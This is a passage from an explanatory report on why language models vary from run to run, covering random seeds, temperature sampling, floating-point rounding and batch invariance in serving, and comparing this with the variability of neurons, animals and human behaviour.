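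Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models from the same family, trained with different random seeds, differed in their probabilities for the next token. Early in training the models grew more alike, because they had all learned little more than how common each word is. They grew less alike when they began to use the context in different ways, even though each was getting better at predicting text. The larger models later became more alike again, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started. Very large models might end up closer still, but these experiments can't confirm it, because the largest models tested had 410 million weights, which is small by current standards. At the end of training, the models agreed well on common words and grammatical words such as "the",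 and much less on rare words, nouns and verbs.

Seeds also matter in fine-tuning, when engineers train an already trained model further for a particular task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned a language model called RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 tasks. On a set of yes-or-no questions, its accuracy was about 85% and varied by only a quarter of a percentage point, yet two runs gave different answers to about one question in twenty. On COPA, a test of reasoning about causes and effects, two runs agreed on only 68% of the questions. But accuracy on COPA also varied by about 13 points, so some of those runs probably failed to learn the task properly.

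### How a language model draws its next token

After training, the weights are fixed and dropout is normally off, so the model calculates the same scores each time it is given the same text, provided the arithmetic is done the same way. Chance enters in a separate step, called decoding, which uses the scores to choose a token.

Suppose the text so far is "For dinner I would like the", and only three tokens are possible. The model gives "fish" a score of 2, "lamb" a score of 1 and "soup" a score of 0. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

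pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum on the bottom runs over all the tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting that spreads or sharpens the probabilities. At T = 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability of "fish" is therefore 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. The table gives the results for three temperatures, and rounding makes some columns add up to slightly more than 1:

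| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fish | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| lamb | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| soup | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

At a temperature (T) of 1, a token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The same lead makes it 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5, but only 1.6 times as likely at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the probability. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so programs usually pick the highest-scoring token at that setting.

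A pseudo-random number generator then supplies a number between 0 and 1. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, explains the draw as a lookup. At T = 1, "fish" covers the range from 0 to 0.67, "lamb" covers 0.67 to 0.91, and "soup" covers the rest. If the generator supplies 0.70, the next token is "lamb". At T = 0.5, the range for "fish" extends to 0.87, so the same number would select "fish".

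Many programs also remove unlikely tokens before the draw. They may keep a fixed number of the most probable tokens (top-k sampling), or the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total (top-p sampling). With a total of 0.9 in this example, the program would keep "fish" and "lamb", which add up to 0.91, and remove "soup". It would then rescale the remaining probabilities to about 0.73 and 0.27.

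The program adds the chosen token to the text and the model calculates new scores. After "lamb", tokens that lead to "with mint sauce" become more likely than they would be after "fish". One different draw can therefore change everything that follows. A real model chooses from tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens at each step. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that with 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible 20-token continuations, though nearly all would be gibberish with negligible probability.

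A standard network goes through the same layers in the same order every time, rather than exploring random lines of thought and picking one. When a "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, those steps are also made of tokens drawn at random. Two runs may reason differently because hundreds or thousands of these draws happen before the answer begins.

### From a token to an action

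In a chat, a different token may only change the wording. It can matter more in an agent, a program that lets a language model take actions such as searching a database or editing a file. Hydari and Iqbal describe the agent as a loop. Each round starts from the agent's current state, which includes the goal, the conversation so far, the tools available and the condition of the outside world. The model writes text, the program interprets it as an action and carries it out, and the result becomes part of the state for the next round.

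The paper's main example is an agent that handles a customer's dispute about a refund. With made-up scores and a temperature of 1, the agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order, a 20% chance of passing the case to a human, a 14% chance of asking a question and a 2% chance of denying the request. Suppose one run draws the token that begins "look up the order" and another draws the one that begins "escalate". The first run now has the order details to work with, while the second has handed the case over, and the two runs may not converge in later rounds.

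Small chances also add up over a long task. If an agent takes 20 actions and has a 98% chance of choosing the most likely one each time, it will choose the most likely action at every step in about two runs out of three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Not every departure matters, since an agent that opens two files in the opposite order may end up with the same result. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate how the differences can grow but do not measure how often this happens in real systems.

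They also point out that the draw is only one reason why an agent may behave differently. Their typology separates the layers at which variation appears:

| Layer | Example | What would help to repeat or control it |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The draw selects "escalate" instead of "look up" | The same seed, model, text and settings |
| Model computation and serving | The scores themselves shift slightly | Control of the hardware and software, which customers of a hosted model usually lack |
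| Context | The agent retrieves different documents before the model runs | A saved copy of everything the model received |
| Interpretation and control | A time limit expires and the program tries again | The same program, rules and timing |
| Tools and surroundings | Someone has updated the database since the last run | Recorded results from every tool |
| Business outcome | A customer gets a refund in one run but not in another | Tracing and measuring whole runs, since no single setting controls this |

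The variation in the last row results from the other five. Of those five, only token sampling depends on a deliberate random draw. A web page can change between two runs even if the seed is fixed, so an agent with no random draws could still surprise its owner.

### The same seed gives the same answer

The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, whose seed determines every number it produces. Suppose two computers have the same weights and the same text, do the arithmetic in the same way, and start their generators from the same seed. They calculate the same probabilities and draw the same number, so they select the same token. Both computers then have the same longer text, and their generators are in the same state, so they also select the same next token and every token after it.

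Hydari and Iqbal provide a program that demonstrates this with two copies of GPT-2, a small language model. Each copy draws every token from the 50 most probable, at a temperature of 0.8. If both run on an ordinary processor with the same software and seed, they should write the same 40 tokens, even though each token comes from a "random" draw.

If the weights, input, seed and arithmetic are all fixed, a language model always gives the same answer. Like the output of the small number generator described earlier, the answer looks random only to someone who lacks some of this information.

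Researchers use fixed seeds to control chance in an experiment. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), almost every answer had its own seed. vLLM, the software that ran the models, gives each seeded request its own random number generator, so the numbers used for one answer do not depend on which other questions the computer is handling.

### Why designers want the draw

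Designers could make a system easier to predict by always taking the most likely token instead of drawing one at random, but the resulting text tends to become repetitive, because the most likely continuation of a phrase is often something that has already appeared. Users may also want variety, as when someone asks for ten different names for a café.

The draw also makes it worthwhile to try a problem more than once. If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts, ten attempts with fresh draws will include at least one success about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Without the draw, the model would normally repeat the same attempt, including any mistakes. Extra attempts are most useful when there is a way to check the answers, such as a set of tests for a computer program.

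Training can depend on variety too. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. This is close to the teaching by rewards and punishments that Turing proposed. If the model gave the same answer to a question every time, the program would have no other answers to compare it with, and the model could never find a method that wasn't already its most likely choice.

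Random differences between whole networks can also be useful. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several networks on each medical image and sending the case to a human expert when they disagree. This works only because the networks don't all make the same mistakes. Variety has no value for other jobs, such as copying dates from invoices into a spreadsheet, and the operator can turn off the random draw by setting the temperature to zero.

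## Why do language models vary even when random sampling is switched off?

At a temperature of zero, the program that runs a language model always takes the highest-scoring token and makes no random draw. The same request should then return the same text every time, but it often doesn't, both with commercial models and with models that people run on their own hardware.

Most later research has adopted the explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition, which in turn depends on how busy the server is.

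### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the number's size. If the format has room for three decimal digits, the sum of 1230 and 23.4, which is exactly 1253.4, is rounded to 1250.

The order in which numbers are added can change what is lost to rounding. Ordinary software keeps about 16 significant digits. It calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because 10²⁰ + 0.1 has 22 digits and the 0.1 is rounded away. But it calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1, because the two large numbers cancel first. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

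Rounding works the same way on every run, so it can explain why a model answers two identical requests differently only if something also changes the order of the arithmetic.

### Why parallel processing doesn't explain it

Language models usually run on GPUs, processors whose many cores work at the same time. A common explanation for the variation was that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds up their results as they arrive. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, admitted he had believed this "like many others".

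Some GPU programs do work this way. They use an operation called an atomic add, which guarantees that every core's result is added to the total but doesn't guarantee the order. But calculating a language model's token scores normally involves no atomic adds, because programmers can avoid them with little loss of speed. One core can do a whole sum by itself, or several cores can each add up a fixed share and then combine the shares in a fixed order. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical down to the last bit.

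*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports the same for whole language models. Repeated runs on the same inputs matched exactly as long as the GPU type, the software, the number format and the way the model was split across GPUs did not change.

### How other people's requests change the sum

A server normally processes many requests together in a batch, because handling them one at a time would leave much of the GPU idle. The size of the batch affects how the GPU divides up the work. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two cores that add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. If there is only one request, one core calculates a + b, the other calculates c + d, and the total is (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each core takes whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d.

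With three-digit rounding and the numbers 1000, 4, 4 and 4, the two methods give different totals:

- From left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds to 1000. The same happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1000.
- In pairs, 1000 + 4 again rounds to 1000, but 4 + 4 = 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010.

Other users' requests affect this sum only by changing the amount of work in the batch, not through their content. Many standard GPU programs lack batch invariance, which means that their answer to one request can depend on how many others they process at the same time. In one test, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of numbers by a large table, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669.25, in sums of products as large as a million. Running the test again gives the same difference, so each calculation is deterministic.

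A user can't see how many other people are sending requests, and the number changes all the time. The company considers this the main reason nearly all hosted language models vary at temperature zero. The server as a whole can still be deterministic, because exactly the same set of requests would produce the same answers. The problem also affects servers that use chips other than GPUs, because they process requests in batches too.

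### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, including the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight answers account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so at least 72 arose because the other 992 answers diverged later.

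The company then replaced the standard programs with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were now identical. This is good evidence for the explanation, although it comes from one prompt and one model. The fix also made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to one component.

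### When a rounding error changes a word

The top token usually scores well above the second, so a tiny error in the scores matters only when the two are almost tied. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, give the example "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. If rounding moves each by 0.001 in opposite directions, "butter" wins, and the model continues the recipe from "butter" instead of "eggs".

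In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary. They ran four models from different companies, each with 8 to 12 billion weights, on four types of chip. In every setup, they repeated the same questions 50 times in batches with other, randomly chosen questions. They then compared the probabilities of the top ten tokens at each step until the texts diverged. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and about 1% varied by 5 points or more.

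But most of the top ten tokens have almost no chance of being selected. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more than those near 0 or 1, although rounding changed the underlying scores by similar amounts across the whole range. The difference comes from softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities. If there are only two tokens and a rounding error raises the score of one by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 for that token rises to 0.525, while a probability of 0.99 rises only to 0.991.

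Rounding therefore has the most effect when the model's probabilities are evenly spread. Fu and colleagues found much the same pattern for every model and chip they tested, but they tested no model larger than 12 billion weights and always used a single GPU. They also note that rounding errors affect answers at higher temperatures, because the errors change the probabilities used for the random draw.

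Once one token has changed, the texts soon have little in common. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in batches of varying size, with 512 tokens per answer. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched all the way through. But after the first difference, most differed again almost immediately. This resembles chaos, except that a rounding error may have no visible effect until two candidate tokens are nearly tied.

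A model's wording can change without changing its answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school-level maths problems at temperature zero and changed only how many problems the server handled at once. Across three levels of load, the text changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. Overall accuracy changed by at most about a third of a percentage point.

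### More digits, less variation

Most models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, so it stores 1.00012 as 1. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the format matters by running four models on five maths and programming benchmarks at temperature zero. They repeated each test in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests.

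The table shows how much the results of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied across the 12 configurations. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with slightly more digits than BF16. The figures are standard deviations, in percentage points for accuracy and in tokens for the length of an answer:

| Format | AIME'24, accuracy | AIME'24, length | MATH500, accuracy | MATH500, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
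| BF16 | 9.15 | 9,190 | 1.04 | 2,774 |
| FP16 | 5.74 | 5,990 | 1.12 | 2,090 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 139 |

The figure of 9.15 points is the largest in the paper's main results, but AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point. The variation in length is harder to dismiss. Reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens, which gives them many more chances to reach a near tie, and a different line of reasoning can be much longer. Answers from the two models that don't write out long reasoning varied in length by only about 120 and 210 tokens on AIME'24 in BF16.

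With FP32, the order of addition still affects the last digit, but the difference is so small that it rarely changes which of two tokens scores higher. FP32 takes twice as much memory as 16-bit formats, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and doing the arithmetic in 32.

Their paper attributes the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab quotes that passage as an example of the mistaken explanation. The paper's measurements do not depend on the explanation, because batch size, GPU type and the number of GPUs can all change how the work is divided.

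### Other inputs that users can't see

Server load is only one of these hidden inputs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* explains that splitting a model across a different number of GPUs also changes the order of addition, even if the programs are batch-invariant. If a provider moves a request to a larger machine, the answer may therefore change.

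Earlier requests can also affect the answer. If two requests begin with the same text, a server can save time by storing its calculations for that text and reusing them for the second request. It then has fewer tokens to process, which can change how it groups the additions. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time, so the batch size is always one. The answers can still differ depending on whether the server reuses stored calculations.

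So a user who sends the same prompt twice may not be giving the system the same input, because the full input also includes the other requests in the batch, the stored calculations and the hardware. The user lacks this information, but the machine has no random element. Turing warned that it is hard to tell missing information from randomness by watching a machine, and even experienced developers who knew that the answers varied were wrong about the cause.

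### How widely deterministic serving is in use

Engineers soon began to adopt the fix. Twelve days after the Thinking Machines article, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models. Its main open-source rival, vLLM, also introduced a batch-invariant mode. An early version of the mode's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, listed only two recent series of Nvidia GPUs. By November 2026, vLLM also supported the mode on older Nvidia GPUs and on AMD and Intel chips, and a separate version supported it on Huawei's Ascend chips. But the mode was still in beta and off by default.

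The Chinese company DeepSeek used batch-invariant programs to both train and run its V4 model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the loss of speed as minimal, though this is the developer's own assessment.

The deterministic modes don't always remove all the variation. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared token scores while changing the batch, the way the server divided a long prompt, and the reuse of stored work. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every test, and SGLang's did so with one of two attention programs. On Gemma 3 4B, both modes produced mismatches in every category. With one of its attention programs, vLLM matched only 193 of 296 pairs when the batch changed. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, and Qin and colleagues note that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug. The mismatches came from particular programs that still changed their arithmetic,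 so they don't suggest that exact repetition is impossible. Qin and colleagues' own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons, across seven models.

Speed is a more serious obstacle. Gond and colleagues had SGLang process 11 requests at once and asked for a deterministic answer to one of them. This put the whole batch into the slower deterministic mode, and output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second. In January 2026 they described deterministic serving as "largely confined to debugging and verification".

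Several groups have since reduced how much determinism slows a model down. Gond and colleagues generate tokens quickly as usual, recheck them in groups of a fixed size, and discard any that differ. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then fill up the batch with dummy entries so that its size stays the same while the model writes its answers. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast programs but stop the batch from influencing which one the server uses. In their tests, the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. The method is new, and its outputs match only on the same hardware, software and settings.

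### Should engineers remove the variation?

Thinking Machines Lab argues that engineers should treat these differences as faults and find their causes, even though language models are already probabilistic. Otherwise, when an answer changes, it's hard to tell whether new code or a busy server caused the change.

The company's other argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which one program generates the answers and another recalculates the probability of each token before adjusting the weights. If the two programs round differently, they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. In the company's experiment, training collapsed partway through when nothing corrected for this mismatch, but ran smoothly when the two programs' results matched exactly.

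Xin and colleagues report a similar contrast. With standard software, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 between steps 299 and 500, and the share of AIME'24 problems solved fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With exact matching, training stayed stable through step 600. But they deliberately chose a recipe known to collapse, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training fails this way.

Exact matching kept training stable in the Thinking Machines experiment, but so did a standard statistical correction for the mismatch. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, part of the documentation for the popular training program verl, says full determinism typically reduces speed by 10–30% and recommends leaving it off in production. The evidence supports the claim that numerical mismatches can ruin a training run, but not that all reinforcement learning needs deterministic serving.

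Joshi and colleagues argue instead that "deterministic inference kills". They say that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible texts, and that a single fixed output hides this range. For example, a model may answer a question correctly in one attempt but fail in many others, or produce a dangerous answer only rarely. Methods that compare several lines of reasoning also need the model's outputs to vary.

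These are good reasons not to judge a model by one answer at temperature zero, but much weaker reasons to keep the rounding errors, which are a poor way to explore what a model might write. If "eggs" has a probability of 0.6 and "butter" 0.4, random sampling at a temperature of 1 selects "butter" in about 40% of attempts. At temperature zero, the model would almost never select "butter", because rounding errors are almost always too small to close the gap. When the two are nearly tied, the share of answers with "butter" depends on server load and the details of the arithmetic, so it does not reliably reflect the model's probabilities.

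Joshi and colleagues draw the same distinction between intended sampling and numerical noise. They want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty rather than uncontrolled noise, which is a reason to remove the noise. Their stronger objection to removing it is that exact repetition slows the model and takes engineering work, and many users would gain little from it.

Deterministic serving also works at temperatures above zero. The example in vLLM's documentation uses a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* recommends a different seed for each request when users want varied but reproducible answers. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers at a temperature of 1, then reran each with the same seed in a different batch. Every rerun matched the original bit for bit. An operator can therefore vary the answers by changing the seed and still repeat any one of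 them exactly, so the variation that remains at temperature zero is not a sign of spontaneity in the machine.

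## How unpredictable are people?

An engineer can make a language model repeat an answer exactly, but nobody can return a person to an earlier state and rerun them. If an experimenter asks someone to make the same movement a hundred times, each attempt is slightly different.

Even so, people may be easy to predict. A friend whose every step is a little different may still turn up at the same café each Friday. As with machines, how predictable a person is depends on the act and on what the predictor knows.

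### Noise in nerve cells

A nerve cell, or neuron, sends a brief electrical pulse called a spike when its voltage passes a threshold. The voltage depends on ion channels, tiny pores in the cell's membrane that let charged atoms through. *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* explains that heat makes each channel open and close at random.

A thick nerve fibre has so many channels that their jumps average out. The squid's giant fibre, which can be a millimetre wide, seems to work deterministically. But some fibres in the mammalian brain are only about 0.2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, and in these a single channel opening by chance can set off a spike without an incoming signal. Below about 0.1 micrometres, such false spikes would be so common that the fibre couldn't carry messages. The thinnest fibres found in animals are about this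 wide.

Synapses, the junctions between neurons, add more noise. When a spike arrives, the synapse may release a packet of about 2,000 signalling molecules, but some synapses often release nothing. The packets differ in size, and the molecules drift across the gap at random. Even if the incoming spikes are identical, the response typically varies in size by more than 20% of its average.

A digital circuit suppresses noise at every gate, and the brain also suppresses some noise. A neuron's threshold blocks small fluctuations. The brain can also pool neurons that carry the same signal. Pooling 100 of them makes the signal 100 times as strong, but independent noise only 10 times as strong. Claude Shannon observed in *Computers and Automata* (1953) that brains work reliably for decades even though their parts are probably no more reliable than a computer's. But when a neuron's voltage is close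 to the threshold, a tiny disturbance can determine whether it fires, just as a rounding error can change a language model's next token when two candidates are nearly tied.

Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the variation is really noise. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* points out that when researchers repeatedly inject the same fluctuating current into an isolated neuron, it fires at almost exactly the same moments each time, and a deterministic model can predict when. Much of the variation in a living brain might therefore come from signals that the experimenter can't see. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* argues instead that a large part of the variation is internal noise, because a synapse has too few molecules for their randomness to average out. Turing's problem applies here too, since hidden causes and true randomness can look the same from outside.

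### Flies with nothing to react to

*Predictable or Not* recounts an observation by the biologist Seymour Benzer. If flies are at one end of a tube and a light is at the other, most run to the light. Benzer separated the flies that ran from those that stayed and tested both groups again. The same percentage ran in each group. An observer could therefore predict how many flies would run but could not use a fly's last choice to predict its next one.

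In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) investigated where such variation comes from. They glued fruit flies to small hooks inside a plain white drum and recorded their attempts to turn for 30 minutes. The flies saw nothing change, yet they kept trying to make sudden turns. If a fly only responds to its surroundings, with some noise added, those turns should come at random intervals, like the clicks of a Geiger counter.

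The 13 flies in the plain drum had too many long gaps between turns for a random process with a fixed average rate. A random process whose average rate also changes at random can produce such gaps, so Maye and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the order of each fly's intervals. Shuffling should make no difference if earlier intervals don't influence later ones, but it did. When the researchers used part of each record to forecast the rest, nonlinear models, in which small differences can grow, gave better forecasts than linear ones.

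Maye and colleagues concluded that the fly's brain generates much of the variation in its behaviour through a few unstable processes that amplify small differences. They call this behaviour "indeterministic" but stress that the underlying processes may be deterministic. In this report's terms, they found evidence of unpredictability and of a mechanism like chaos, but not of true chance.

The study rules out several simple random models but doesn't rule out a role for noise. Even the better models gave weak forecasts of the intervals. In *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2023) re-examined the flies with a different method, estimating the length of the shortest program that could produce a sequence. They also rejected the idea that flies behave randomly when they have nothing to respond to.

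Brembs (2010), in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, explains why evolution might favour unpredictable behaviour. Many fish escape a disturbance in the water by bending into a C shape and darting the other way. The tentacled snake exploits this reflex by disturbing the water on one side of a fish with the rear part of its body, so that the fish darts into its mouth. A cockroach is harder to catch because it runs from a puff of air at an angle that varies from one escape to the next.

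Animals can also adjust how variable they are. In one experiment, researchers heated a tethered fly whenever it began to turn left, and it learned to make fewer left turns. Brembs takes such evidence to show that brains control their own variability, and he bases a biological account of free will on it. His account is related to two-stage theories, in which options arise by chance and the agent selects among them. He argues that animals give up some efficiency to be less predictable. His stronger claim, that predictability "can never be an evolutionarily stable strategy", goes too far. Fish still use the predictable C-shaped escape, presumably because it works against most predators.

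### Why an even random mix is safe

In the game of matching pennies, one player secretly chooses heads or tails and the other guesses. The guesser wins if the guess is right, and the chooser wins if it is wrong. If the chooser picks heads with probability p and the guesser says heads with probability q, the guesser's chance of winning is:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the chooser picks heads with probability ½, a guesser has a ½ chance of winning however often they say heads, even if they know the chooser's strategy. If the chooser picks heads with probability 0.6, a guesser who always says heads wins 60% of the time.

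To be unpredictable, a chooser has to pick heads and tails equally often and make each choice independently of the earlier ones. Someone who strictly alternates uses each half the time, but a guesser who notices the pattern can win every round. But a chooser who plays evenly and independently can't exploit a weak guesser.

Rats can play a version of this game. In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues, 2014), rats chose between a left and a right port while a computer tried to predict each choice from the earlier ones. A rat could get a reward only if the prediction was wrong, so purely random choices would have earned a reward in 50% of trials. Against a weak program that acted only on strong biases, the rats earned rewards in about 42% of trials in the first session, so the program was finding some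 patterns. In later sessions a few rats reached as much as 60%, so they had learned to out-guess the program.

Another group of rats played against a machine-learning program that combined many weak clues. If the first group had made the same choices against this program, their rewards would have fallen to about 31%. But the rats that actually played it varied their choices more and did about as well as the others.

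Tervo and colleagues then secretly changed the game so that one pattern, such as left-left-right, always earned a reward. Rats that had played a medium-strength opponent found the pattern within three sessions, but those that had played the machine-learning program did no better than random choice. They seem to have stopped using the results of their earlier choices to guide new ones. The researchers could switch this behaviour on or off by strengthening or weakening the signals that one brain region, the locus coeruleus, sends to another, the anterior cingulate cortex.

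Another rat experiment suggests that the brain partly separates the predictable and unpredictable influences on an action. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain 'Plays' With Predictability and Randomness* describes rats in a waiting task. Activity in one frontal region reflected the consistent bias in the rats' timing, while activity in another reflected the apparently random variation in it.

### People who try to be random

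People find it difficult to make up random sequences. Wagenaar reviewed experiments that asked them to do this in *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects* (1972). Most of the experiments found systematic errors, and the most common was switching too often between options. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, there is about a 97% chance of getting five or more identical results in a row at least once, but people seem to feel that such a long run can't be random. If someone switches 60% of the time instead of 50%, an opponent trying to predict their choices can win 60% of rounds by always guessing a switch.

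People can get better at producing random sequences with practice. In *Can People Behave "Randomly"?*, Neuringer (1986) gave people repeated feedback on the statistics of their sequences until the sequences passed the same statistical tests as a computer's random numbers. However, they had learned to satisfy those particular tests, and other tests might still have revealed a pattern. Language models also show biases when asked for random numbers.

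In the early 1950s, engineers at Bell Labs built machines that exploited these habits. David Hagelbarger's *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* describes his machine, which used relays (electrically operated switches) to play matching pennies against people. Shannon then built a simpler one. According to Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), the player moved a lever left or right after the machine had secretly made its prediction.

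Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations, based on whether the player had won the earlier of the last two rounds, whether they then switched sides, and whether they won the later one. It recorded whether the player had stayed with the same side or switched the last two times each situation arose. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that they would do it again. Otherwise it made a random prediction.

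Suppose the last two times a player lost, switched and lost again, they then switched once more. The next time the player loses, switches and loses again, the machine predicts another switch. The prediction is correct if the habit lasts for this third occasion, so the machine needs no model of the player's thoughts.

Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against people, or 53.3%, a small advantage but far too large to be luck over so many rounds. When engineers had it play Shannon's simpler machine, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Both machines could make random moves, but a random move wins only half the time, so their advantage over people had to come from switches that followed fixed rules.

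A player who knew how Shannon's machine worked could beat it. In each of the eight situations, the player would do the same thing twice and then the opposite. The machine would predict the same thing a third time and lose. The player would then repeat the new action while the machine guessed at random, and switch again when the machine predicted another repetition. The player would be certain to win every second time and would win half of the other times on average, or 75% overall. Few people could keep track of eight such patterns at once. Tossing a coin is much easier and guarantees an even chance against any guesser, but the unpredictability then comes from the coin.

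### Where people go and how their lives turn out

Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, studied how predictable people's movements are in daily life, when most people aren't trying to outwit a predictor. They used three months of records from 50,000 mobile-phone users, divided the time into hours and identified each location by the nearest phone mast.

They measured uncertainty as entropy, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A typical user's entropy was about 0.8 bits once the order and timing of visits were taken into account, which is like choosing between 1.7 equally likely places (2^0.8). A formula called Fano's inequality turns entropy into a limit on accuracy. If S is the entropy, N the number of places a person visits and Π the highest possible share of correct predictions, then:

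S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

With S = 0.8 and N = 64, Π is about 0.93. The average limit across all users was also 93%, and the limit varied surprisingly little between people who stayed close to home and people who travelled widely.

The 93% is an upper bound, not the accuracy of an actual forecast. Simply guessing that a user would be in their usual place for that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time. The task is also easier than it may sound, because people spend many hours asleep or at work, and the area around a mast can cover several square kilometres. It is harder to predict where someone will go when they leave the house than to predict that they will still be at home in an hour.

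Predictions of how people's lives will turn out are much worse. For *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised a contest based on the Fragile Families study, which had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child. The 160 teams received nearly 13,000 variables about the families, from birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

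The organisers scored the predictions with R², which is 0 if they are no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 if they are perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. These entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

The contest shows that people can have a large amount of data and modern machine learning and still have little idea how a particular child will fare. It doesn't prove that these outcomes depend on chance, because the teams knew nothing about what had happened to the families after the children turned nine, and the surveys could have missed important facts.

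### Predicting a person's answers

Another approach is to simulate a particular person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a standard social survey as that person would. The simulations matched people's real answers about 69% of the time.

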